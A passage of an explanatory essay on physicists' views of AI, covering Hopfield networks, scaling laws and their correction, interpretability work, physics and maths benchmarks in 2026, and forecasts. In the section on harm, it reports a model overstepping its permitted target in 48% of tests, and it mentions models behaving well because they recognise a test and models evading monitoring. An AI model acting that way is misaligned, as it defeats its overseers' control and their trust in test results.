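Verdon's better argument is about competition. Groups that grow and adopt new technology tend to displace groups that don't, so people who want their values to survive should keep up. This argument supplies the missing premise, because it addresses people who already want something. But it depends little on thermodynamics, and it could equally support caution. If machines that didn't share human values won the competition, keeping up would defeat its purpose. The 2022 post states that e/acc has no particular loyalty to biological life. It also dismisses the worry that intelligent machines might have no experiences, claiming that conscious machines would outcompete them. It gives no evidence for this, and none of the theories of consciousness above is well enough established to provide any.

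### What could prove them wrong

All four theories equate a quantity that physicists can define precisely with something else: a collapse with an experience, integration with consciousness, open futures with intelligence, and dissipation with progress. Even if the physics is right, equating the two requires separate evidence from neuroscience or psychology or, in Verdon's case, an ethical argument.

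Penrose and Hameroff made the most testable predictions. Their theory requires a joint quantum state of enormous numbers of tubulins that lasts until the predicted collapse, and it implies that anaesthetics should disrupt this state in proportion to their strength. Nobody has found such a state. But Penrose and Hameroff changed the prediction by a factor of 250,000 when they allowed collapse times as short as 10⁻⁷ seconds instead of 25 milliseconds. If they can do that again, a failed search will be weaker evidence against the theory. Tegmark's measure gave a definite number, 37 bits, which he himself thought was too small. The causal entropic force model predicted the behaviour of simulated carts well, but poorly predicted how apes behave with grapes. Verdon's argument makes no clear prediction, because he could blame any slowdown in AI development on the people who had resisted it.

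## Physicists who became AI and AI safety researchers

One of Ballantyne's remedies for trespassing is to acquire the missing expertise, and many physicists have done so by going to work on AI. They hold that a person earns a view on AI by building it, measuring it or looking inside it. Several fear AI as much as Hawking did and can support more of their claims with experiments, but some also profit from the systems they warn about.

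### John Hopfield's network and his warning

John Hopfield was a physicist of solids and liquids. In 1982 he described a neural network that recalls memories, using mathematics that physicists had developed for magnets. In the usual version, each unit i has a state sᵢ of +1 or −1, each pair of units has a connection of strength wᵢⱼ, and the network as a whole has an energy:

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

The sum runs over all pairs of different units, counted in both orders. A positive connection lowers the energy when its two units are in the same state, and a negative one lowers it when they differ. To recall a memory, the network goes through its units and flips each one if doing so would lower the energy, until no flip would lower it further.

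Suppose three units store the pattern + + −. The first two agree, so their connection is +1, and the other two connections are −1. If someone enters the damaged pattern + − −, the energy is 1. Flipping the second unit lowers it to −3, and no other single flip lowers it, so the network restores the stored pattern.

In 1985 Geoffrey Hinton, David Ackley and Terrence Sejnowski used statistical physics to build the Boltzmann machine, a related network that could learn. Sejnowski had been Hopfield's doctoral student, according to *这届AI大佬，都是学物理的* (Zhou 2026), a Chinese article on physicists in AI.

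Hopfield was 91 when he and Hinton won the Nobel Prize in October 2024, and he used the occasion to warn about AI. According to AFP, he said that, as a physicist, he was "very unnerved" by something that has no control and that he didn't understand well enough to know its limits. He compared the danger to ice-nine, a substance in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that was meant to help soldiers cross mud but freezes the oceans. He had also signed the 2023 pause letter.

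He was mostly describing a gap in his own understanding, which he could judge well without being an authority on language models. The prize didn't make him one, since he had no part in building them and they work differently from his network.

### Kaplan's doubts about recruiting physicists

In May 2016 Jared Kaplan was an assistant professor of physics at Johns Hopkins University. He talked to Holden Karnofsky, the head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, about how to interest physicists in AI research, especially in reducing AI's risks. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, May 24, 2016* (2016), he expected them to be hard to persuade. Most physicists didn't think such work was important, but they typically knew too little about it to engage with the technical arguments, and might not think it worth their time to learn.

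He also thought that a research agenda, a stack of papers and a few credible supporters would not impress them, because scientists often see people promote a new subfield using results that turn out to be wrong. Two years earlier, Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek had signed an article about the danger. Kaplan suggested that senior physicists could attend one conference and then lend their credibility to a second one for younger people, who were more open to changing careers. He thought grants might work too, but only in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, since scientists tend to use smaller ones to continue their existing work.

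If Kaplan was right about what physicists knew, their doubts about AI risk in 2016 were worth little, and so were warnings from physicists who had not studied the subject.

Many physicists did move into AI in the following years, though mostly for other reasons. Zhou describes one who changed direction after the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and another, Jiang Xu, who felt he had been born about a hundred years too late for physics. Kaplan had worked on particle physics, cosmology and string theory, and was frustrated by how slowly they advanced. Friends told him AI was becoming important, and in early 2018 he began spending part of his time on it.

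Kaplan later helped build the language model GPT-3 and the programming model Codex at OpenAI, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jared Kaplan, PhD*. In 2021 he and six colleagues left to found Anthropic. In October 2024 he took over responsibility for the company's Responsible Scaling Policy from Sam McCandlish, another physicist among the founders. The policy ties the safeguards on a model to how dangerous its abilities are.

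### The scaling laws

Kaplan's reputation in AI rests largely on *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), a paper he led with McCandlish at OpenAI. They and their colleagues studied how a model's error depends on its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it.

They measured a language model's error by its loss. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a lot of text. A model that always gave the right token a 5% chance would have a loss of about 3.0, and one that always gave it a 50% chance would have about 0.7.

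Kaplan and his colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network, mostly connection strengths). They found three power laws:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and C is the amount of computation in petaflop/s-days, each of which is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. Each law holds when the other two quantities do not limit performance, and the third also assumes that developers divide computation optimally between a larger model and longer training.

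| Tenfold increase in | Exponent | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 20% |
| Computing power | 0.050 | 11% |

For example, the first law gives a model with 100 million parameters a loss of 2.83. Ten times as many parameters multiply the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, reducing it to 2.38. On average, the smaller model's uncertainty about the next token is equivalent to a choice among 17 equally likely tokens, and the larger model's to a choice among 11. The next tenfold increase again cuts the loss by 16%, so each step adds ten times as many parameters as the last but lowers the loss by slightly less. Halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters.

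The exponents are small, but the regularity was valuable. Because the computing law held over eight orders of magnitude, a company could train cheap models and estimate how well an expensive one would do before paying for it. The network's shape had little effect, even when the ratio of its width to its depth varied by a factor of 40. Kaplan and his colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking its molecules.

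They also worked out where the laws had to fail. Under their recipe for allocating computing power, the amount of data grew so slowly that the third law would eventually predict a lower loss than the second law allowed. They estimated that this would happen at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. They cautioned that a smooth fall in loss might hide sudden changes in what a model can do, so the formulas did not forecast particular abilities.

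### What the 2020 paper got wrong

Kaplan and his colleagues were wrong about how to divide computing power between model size and data. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of computing power has to choose between a larger model and more data. Kaplan's group estimated that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is the computing power, and the best amount of data only as C^0.27. By that estimate, a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about 5.5 times as large and train it on 1.8 times as much data. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two tokens per parameter.

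Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models at the AI company DeepMind for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They concluded that a model's size and its training data should grow in equal proportion as computing power increases. With ten times the computing power, the model should be about 3.2 times as large and trained on about 3.2 times as much data. They tested this with a model called Chinchilla, which used about the same computing power as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but was a quarter of the size and trained on more than four times as much data. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

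They fitted a different formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text exactly. The other two terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too little data. With the constants that Pearce and Song (2024) give in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, the penalties come out as follows:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Predicted loss |
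|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.97 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.09 | 0.14 | 1.92 |

Gopher's shortage of data added four times as much to its loss as its shortage of parameters did, so it made sense to shrink the model and train it for longer.

Finding out why the 2020 recipe was wrong took another two years. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Developers usually lower it gradually during training, and the 2020 study had used the same long schedule for every run, which made short runs perform worse than they could have. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) and found that the schedule explained little. They first reproduced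 the original result, getting an exponent for model size of about 0.84 (the 2020 paper had 0.88 before a correction brought it to 0.73). Counting the computation in the network's last layer lowered the exponent to 0.71. Shortening the warm-up at the start of training, which had been far too long for small models, lowered it to 0.60. Tuning the training settings for each model size brought it to 0.50, as Hoffmann and colleagues had found.

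Pearce and Song attribute most of the difference to the 2020 study's omission of embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers the network can use. Kaplan and his colleagues had left them out because doing so made the curves cleaner. Embeddings are a small share of a large model's parameters but can be half of a small model's, and most of the models in the study were small. When Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's formula to simulate small models without counting embeddings, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78.

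Their formula correctly let the effects of model size and data interact, whereas Hoffmann's correction adds a separate penalty for each. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) restores the interaction with one extra exponent. On the paper's own training runs, this cut the average error in predicting the largest runs from 5.2% to 0.7%.

The mistake was expensive because for two years companies built models that were too large for their data. But the 2020 paper's claims were precise enough for competitors to test, and they did. Few other statements by physicists about AI have been checked as thoroughly.

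### Others who moved

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, started a physics doctorate at Princeton, switched to studying nerve cells in the retina, and built a device to record many of them at once. He worked on AI at Baidu, Google and OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. McCandlish studied quantum gravity at Stanford. Zhou reports that about two thirds of Anthropic's first 15 or so employees had doctorates in physics, and that Amodei likes to hire physicists because they learn quickly.

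In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI*, Roberts, a theoretical physicist who joined OpenAI in 2024, compared the company to the Manhattan Project, where physicists went in the 1940s because it was "the place to be". He rejects the idea that neural networks are black boxes. Nobody tracks every molecule in a gas, but physicists can derive its temperature and pressure from their average behaviour. He hopes to explain what a network does from the statistics of its parameters in the same way. Adam Brown, who worked on black holes and cosmology at Stanford, has led a team at Google DeepMind that works on mathematical and scientific reasoning.

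Other physicists went into AI safety. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argued in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* that people should not build AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. He wants to prevent what Roberts went to OpenAI to help build. Steven Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics from Berkeley, works on how to make an AI safe if it learns the way a human brain does. He expects the worst danger to come from such systems, not from language models.

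### Simplex and the geometry of belief

Paul Riechers, a theoretical physicist, and Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, founded the research organisation Simplex to study what goes on inside neural networks. They use computational mechanics, a theory that physicists developed to find the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) applied the theory to transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

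The theory distinguishes between knowing how a process works and knowing what state it is in. Suppose a machine prints 0, then 1, then a random binary digit, and repeats this forever. Someone who knows the rule but starts reading at an unknown point sees a 1. This is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random digit, so the random digit comes next with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If another 1 follows, the first must have been the fixed one and the second the random one, so the next digit has to be 0. A belief state is the set of probabilities that the reader assigns to the machine's possible states. For a process with three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the state.

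Shai and colleagues tested whether a transformer keeps track of such beliefs when its only training is to predict the next token:

1. They chose a process with three hidden states and three tokens, and calculated the correct belief state after every possible sequence. Plotted in the triangle, the points form an intricate fractal.
2. They trained a small transformer on sequences from the process, without giving it any information about the hidden states.
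3. They recorded the 64 numbers that represent each sequence inside the network, just before it makes its prediction.
4. They used linear regression to look for a flat, two-dimensional view of those numbers that matched the belief states.

The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when the researchers fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the sequences, the fractal collapsed to a point, so the regression wasn't simply producing the shape they were looking for.

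In a second process, two random digits precede a third that depends on both, and different belief states often lead to the same prediction for the next token. The network kept these states distinct, although predicting only the next token would not require it. Distances between its internal states closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) but matched differences in the next-token prediction much less well (R² = 0.31). For this process, the pattern was spread over several layers.

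This bears on Carroll's remark in 2023 that it would be "remarkable" if training on plausible text produced a model of the world. In these small cases, training produced a record of the probabilities the network should assign to the states of a hidden world. But the processes had at most five hidden states and three tokens. A full map of such beliefs for ordinary language would not fit inside any existing model, so a real language model would have to compress it. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether the network uses the pattern to make its predictions. The hope for AI safety is that researchers who know what shape to look for could read a model's beliefs directly instead of relying on its output.

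### What they now say about danger

In December 2025 Kaplan told *The Guardian* that people would have to decide by about 2030 whether to let AI systems train themselves to become more powerful, which he saw as the ultimate risk. He was describing Good's intelligence explosion, which his own company might now set off. In June 2026 Anthropic asked AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began to build their own successors, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*.

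In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote on 4 December that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". He was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on loss and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but thought loss had serious drawbacks as a limit. It measures only the first stage of training, on text, and not the second, in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems and write code. Phoenix's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Companies could also make their loss look worse without weakening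 the model, or shift their effort to the second stage, where Kaplan thinks the risk of misbehaviour may be greater. He would also track overall ability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Amodei's tone has varied. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called AI a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable" and criticised people who think about its risks in a quasi-religious way. By September he was saying "We need to slow down" in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

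### The commercial stake

The obvious objection is that these people sell AI. Zhou put Anthropic's value at up to about $1.4 trillion at its planned stock market listing in November 2026. A warning that a product might overpower humanity advertises the product's power and helps them lobby for rules that shut out cheaper rivals. Even a slowdown might suit the seller. Albergotti (2026) suggested in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race for the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch.

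Some evidence counts against the simplest version of this. In 2016, nearly five years before Anthropic existed, Kaplan was discussing how to get physicists to work on AI risk. Talk of extinction can also be bad for business. In September 2026 an Anthropic safety researcher said the company believed AI "could kill all humans" within a decade, and The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that the remark might complicate the listing.

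A stake in an AI company can also push researchers the other way, towards believing that the danger is manageable and that their company should keep going. That belief deserves the most scrutiny because the whole business depends on it. People who think AI is too dangerous to build, or that it will never amount to much, are also unlikely to take a job building it, so agreement among those who did is weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers at non-profit organisations have a smaller stake, since their funding depends on donors who take the danger seriously. Hopfield had neither stake, but he also knew less about current models.

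The stake matters least for claims that outsiders can check. DeepMind, a competitor, corrected the scaling laws, and anyone with a modest computer can repeat Simplex's experiment. The stake matters much more for Amodei's view that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", which Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, quotes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are great. He also believes AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland answers that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China. Research on AI could in principle show whether Amodei is right about safety, but Kaplan, in an article published four days after Amodei's,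 still wrote of "our uncertainties about alignment".

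## Does a machine need understanding to be capable or dangerous?

Kaplan's warning about recursive self-improvement concerns what AI systems can do, and it would be just as urgent if they had no inner life. Hawking and Tegmark likewise argued that a sufficiently competent machine is dangerous whether or not it understands anything. Penrose and the physicists who called chatbots imitators think a machine without understanding can't become that competent.

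These positions are compatible. Someone could agree with Hawking that a machine able to outplan everyone would be dangerous, and with Penrose that nobody will ever build one. The dispute is over whether a lack of understanding limits what machines can do.

### Performance and awareness

"Understanding" can mean the ability to apply an idea to new cases, notice when it stops applying and find mistakes in its use. It can also mean inner awareness, the experience of seeing why something is true. People usually have both, so a teacher who sets an unfamiliar problem rarely needs to ask which one the problem tests.

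Carroll's questions about the skillet and the chessboard tested performance. If understanding means performing well, capability requires it almost by definition, and the interesting question is how much of it machines have. Penrose uses the word to mean awareness, and he claims that people can do mathematics as well as they do because they are conscious. No exam can detect awareness, but a computer that showed mathematical insight would still be evidence against his claim, because he is certain that no computer is conscious. Someone less certain could explain the result by supposing that the computer had become conscious.

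### Fifty unpublished problems

In spring 2026 Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, gave a leading AI model a problem he had solved but never published, so it couldn't have memorised the answer. The model got the problem wrong but did better than he expected (Kagan-Kans 2026, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*). Raju and Praneeth Netrapalli of Google DeepMind then collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in areas from fluid flow to cosmology.

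Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) published the results in October as *TheoPhysEval*. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Most of the answers were numbers that are hard to guess. Five AI agents tried all the problems without hints, once with web access and once without.

| Agent | Correct with web (of 50) | Correct without web | Cost per problem with web |
|---|---|---|---|
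| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 49 | 46 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $6.23 |

One problem concerned a kind of black hole in four-dimensional spacetime. A published paper had solved a similar problem in five dimensions. An agent had to find the right method, rewrite the equations for four dimensions and solve them numerically, taking care at the points where they break down. Even Raju, who had co-written that paper, needed about a day. Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, the mistake one would expect from a machine that splices together other people's text. Astra and Opus adapted the formulas to four dimensions and got the right answer.

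Chandra and colleagues call the problems "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend a known result by known techniques. The small difference between the two columns of scores also suggests that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. A sceptic could therefore attribute the results to memory and routine, but adapting a known method correctly to a new case is a large part of what physicists mean when they say that a student understands the method.

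The errors that Astra found are harder to explain by memory. According to a comment by Raju, which Tabarrok (2026) reprints in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, Astra first scored in the high eighties out of 100. The organisers showed it the experts' solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. It replied that the experts had made the mistakes, and the experts checked and found subtle errors in their own calculations. A system that only produced plausible continuations of text would probably have accepted the experts' answer and invented a mistake of its own.

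The score of 98% is a little less certain than it looks. Each agent had only one attempt under each condition, and some contributors had used AI to help solve their problems, so a few answers may have leaked. Checking the experts' work mainly where Astra disagreed with them could also raise Astra's score but not lower it. No other agent solved the one problem Astra missed, which gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. The solution departed slightly from the terms of the question.

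Faulty answer keys had made earlier models look worse too. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), the physicist Sous and colleagues at Yale had experts check six older physics benchmarks. They traced most of the supposedly wrong answers they examined to bad reference solutions, bad grading or unclear questions. After corrections, the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, on the physics part of one well-known exam rose from 47% to 79%. The lower score partly reflected flaws in the exam, so it was not proof of a limit on the model's ability.

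### What physicists do with it

Raju has no plans for a second version of the test. "We've kind of hit the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do," he told Kagan-Kans. He slept badly for a couple of nights after seeing the results. The Chinese news site Huxiu reports that he isn't taking new doctoral students for now. Students used to develop their judgement by doing calculations like these.

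Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin supplied one of the faulty solutions. He now runs AI agents around the clock and sends Astra one of his old papers each day, and it comments on nearly all of them. OpenAI gives him an expensive subscription for free. Juan Maldacena, an eminent theorist of quantum gravity, was more restrained. He told Kagan-Kans that he uses AI for "some calculations" and to search the literature, and that it helps physicists with calculations that used to be too long to attempt.

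Matthew Schwartz of Harvard went further and tried to direct a whole project through Claude. In his essay *vibe physics*, he reports that they produced a paper in two weeks instead of the usual year, after more than 110 drafts. Claude was fast and tireless but "sloppy enough" that only someone who knew the subject could judge its work. He concluded that AI was "not doing end-to-end science yet". By March 2026 he was showing early-career physicists a slide that read "AI will keep getting better and better at physics. We will not," as Chua (2026) reports in *Is 'vibe physics' the future?*

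His Harvard colleague Andrew Strominger was unimpressed by ChatGPT at first, because its clever-sounding answers didn't survive scrutiny. The Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes how he later made a discovery with the help of a more powerful version. Sarah Demers, who chairs Yale's physics department, had never typed anything into ChatGPT or Claude, according to Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026). Her reasons include the models' use of other people's writing without credit, but she welcomes AI for tuning particle experiments.

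These physicists chose to talk about AI, and some get free access to it or work with its makers, so they aren't a representative sample. But they are describing their own speciality, where they can tell a good calculation from one that only looks good, so their testimony is better evidence than Kaku's remarks about chatbots.

### Where the machines still fall short

Before calculating anything, a physicist has to decide what to calculate, and Chandra and colleagues find current agents poor at this. When asked for new research problems, the agents dwell on details that people find uninteresting. When a problem proves too hard, they seldom switch to an easier one that is still worth solving. The researchers admit that they can't quantify these impressions.

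*FrontierPhysics* (2026) is a benchmark of 56 tasks that 42 physicists drew from their own research. Each task requires an agent to read the literature, plan and carry out the work, and write a paper. The best of 26 configurations passed 46 of 168 attempts, or 27%. Reviewers blamed weak reasoning and a lack of expert intuition more than gaps in knowledge. An agent can therefore be nearly perfect at answering questions someone else has posed and still fail most of the time when it has to do the whole job.

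In *Is Physics Dead?* (2026), Sous gives a historical example of the missing ability. In 1983 Robert Laughlin wanted to explain an effect involving far too many interacting electrons for any computer to follow. Nobody had told him which features of the electrons he could ignore, but he guessed a formula with the right symmetry, and the guess won him a Nobel Prize.

Deep questions in physics also have no known answers to check a theory against. Marcela Carena, who directs the Perimeter Institute in Canada, told *The New York Times* that a theory can be perfectly consistent and still not describe nature. Quantum gravity is the extreme case, because testing it would take experiments far beyond existing technology. In November 2026 Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at both Stanford and OpenAI, posted an 83-page theory of quantum gravity that he had developed partly with Astra. Physicists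 soon disagreed about whether it worked, as Faisal (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory*. The theory doesn't meet Deutsch's test, because a person chose the problem. It may also be decades before anyone can tell whether the theory is right.

None of this shows that there is a limit to what the models can do. In September Raju reported that the leading models could solve about 60% of his problems, and a month later the best one had solved 98%. The gap in research judgement may close just as fast, or it may persist, because developers can easily reward a model for a correct number but have no equally reliable way to reward good judgement.

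### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics has a better answer key than physics, because a fluent but empty argument fails when Lean checks it.

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed that check in November. Bernhard Riemann hypothesized in 1859 that all the interesting zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. If they do, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as anyone could hope. Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, with a four-page note, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Torres stresses that the checks show the proof is correct but don't explain it.

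Although Alpöge guided Claude, his note credits it with at least one specific idea, the choice of a length in one part of the argument, according to the bibliography of *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026). OpenAI's models needed less guidance for their October results, most of which came from a single prompt. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) counts 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems, and about half were unverified when OpenAI released them.

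Physicists had a larger part in judging the proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that a model had found one. David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on the strong force, chaired a committee of five experts to examine the proof.

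In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, published on 25 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote that a computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid, so the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The theorem OpenAI had put forward was slightly too weak to show that the result was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee devised stronger tests, which the proof passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the proof relies. The proof settles half of a Millennium Prize problem and leaves the other half, the "mass gap", open.

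A similar argument followed OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits the result to 10,000 AI agents and counts it as a solution to the prize problem. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* denies that it solves the problem, because the proof concerns fluids subject to an outside force, a case that mathematicians expected to be much easier. People still had to decide what the machines had proved and whether it was worth proving. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* similarly concedes that the company's October manuscripts are "raw research data" that researchers have yet to turn into understanding.

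Mathematicians also use the same models for more limited tasks. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026) studies a simpler, two-dimensional relative of Yang–Mills theory. Its main ideas came from the mathematicians themselves, who used AI to prove seven technical steps.

### What is left of Penrose's case

Penrose's formal argument concerned an idealised mind. No number of proofs by Claude or Astra could refute it, because a machine might always fail at the next one. The proofs of 2026 therefore don't change logicians' assessment of the argument.

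But Penrose also expected real computers to lack the insight that real mathematicians have, and this expectation has held up poorly. Koellner gave Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis added as an example of a system whose consistency nobody could judge. People now know that it is consistent, assuming that Lean's own logic is. They learned this from millions of lines of code, written with a machine's help and checked by another program that followed rules, rather than through an act of insight that no machine could share.

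Penrose could reasonably reply that people first have to trust Lean's logic, and that recognising sound axioms is the ability he meant. No program has shown that people don't need this ability. But this is a much smaller claim than the one many readers took from *The Emperor's New Mind*, because a machine given its axioms by people can still outdo them at everything built on those axioms. He could add that Claude learned mathematics from conscious people, but students do too, and they still get credit for the theorems they later prove.

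Penrose's remark that AI won't be conscious "unless they bring new ideas" puts him in a more awkward position. If the idea that Alpöge credits to Claude counts as new, Penrose must either allow that Claude might be conscious or drop the condition. Dropping it would be wiser, because a 17-million-line proof is the same whether or not the system that helped to write it experienced anything, so the proof is not evidence for or against Claude's consciousness.

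### Harm without an answer about consciousness

In Hawking's analogy, the dam builder drowned the ants because he was competent and indifferent to them. Tests already show a modest version of this. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its successor.

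Overstepping a target in a test is far less serious than ending the human race, and the figure comes from a company that was advertising a better-behaved model. But people could see that GPT-5.6 Sol had broken the rules without deciding whether it was aware of anything. OpenAI didn't need a theory of consciousness to improve this behaviour either, and it reports that Astra overstepped in 0% of cases. The improvement is welcome, although a model might also behave well because it recognises a test.

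The shortcomings physicists see in AI offer little protection. Models do best at tasks where success is easy to check, and many harmful tasks are of this kind, such as breaking into a computer. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, which doesn't require Laughlin's taste in problems. Poor judgement might even make a capable system more dangerous, because the system could carry out a bad plan very well. But a lack of judgement does limit some of the larger dangers. An AI that can't choose promising experiments will be slow to redesign itself, and a takeover would require sound decisions over a long time with no easy way to check them.

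### What would change the argument

The strongest evidence for Hawking and Tegmark's side would be an AI choosing its own question and producing a theory whose surprising prediction an experiment then confirmed. That result would count against both Penrose's expectation and Deutsch's stricter test, and nobody could attribute it to a clever prompt. A rise in the *FrontierPhysics* pass rate from 27% to near Astra's score on *TheoPhysEval* would be weaker evidence but could come much sooner.

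The best evidence for the sceptics would be a task that competent people do routinely and that successive models keep failing, even after developers have trained them hard on it. Choosing research problems is the obvious candidate at the moment. The sceptics would have to specify the task in advance, because they can always find something the latest model does badly. They would also have to wait, because for the first few years a permanent limit looks the same as a delay.

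Evidence that machines are capable would not prove that they are dangerous. If models kept getting better at research without becoming harder to control, both Penrose's claim of a ceiling on machine ability and Tegmark's claim of danger would be wrong.

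## How physicists' dated predictions about AI turned out

Physicists have been making dated predictions about AI since the 1990s, and some of those dates have now passed. Michio Kaku has the longest record of such predictions. In *Visions*, first published in 1997, Kaku (1998) wrote that physicists had been "particularly successful at predicting the broad outlines of the future". He argued that they had helped to invent the transistor, the laser and the World Wide Web, and that scientists now knew the basic laws of matter, life and computation well enough to see where technology was heading. He also interviewed more than 150 scientists so that the book would report a consensus rather than one man's opinions.

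### The scoring rule

A prediction is right if the event happened by the deadline and wrong if it didn't. A prediction that something will not happen is wrong as soon as it happens. Until the event happens or the deadline passes, it is too early to tell. A prediction is too vague to score if nothing could show it to be false, as when it says only that something "may" happen or is "plausible".

Under this rule, an event that arrives decades early still counts as right, although the forecaster misjudged the speed.

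### Conversation, common sense and robots

In *Visions*, Kaku expected that by 2050 people would have "relatively interesting conversations" with robots. Chatbots made that possible in 2022, 28 years early, so he was right if software without a body counts as a robot. He was less optimistic in *Technological Notes*, a column in The Independent from about 1999, where he wrongly expected people in 2050 to talk to computers in "a highly stylised and simple English".

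Kaku explained in the column that he was so pessimistic because computers didn't know that water is wet or that mothers are older than their children, and a robot would need several hundred million such statements to reason like a child. He gave the same figure in 2011, in an interview about his book *Physics of the Future* (The Christian Science Monitor's *Is this sci fi*). He assumed that programmers would have to write these statements down, but language models learned most of them from text. He had described machines that learn in *Visions*, including Hopfield's networks and a program by Sejnowski that taught itself overnight to read English aloud. But he thought such machines would have to merge with the rule-based kind before a robot could think freely, and that this would take about forty years.

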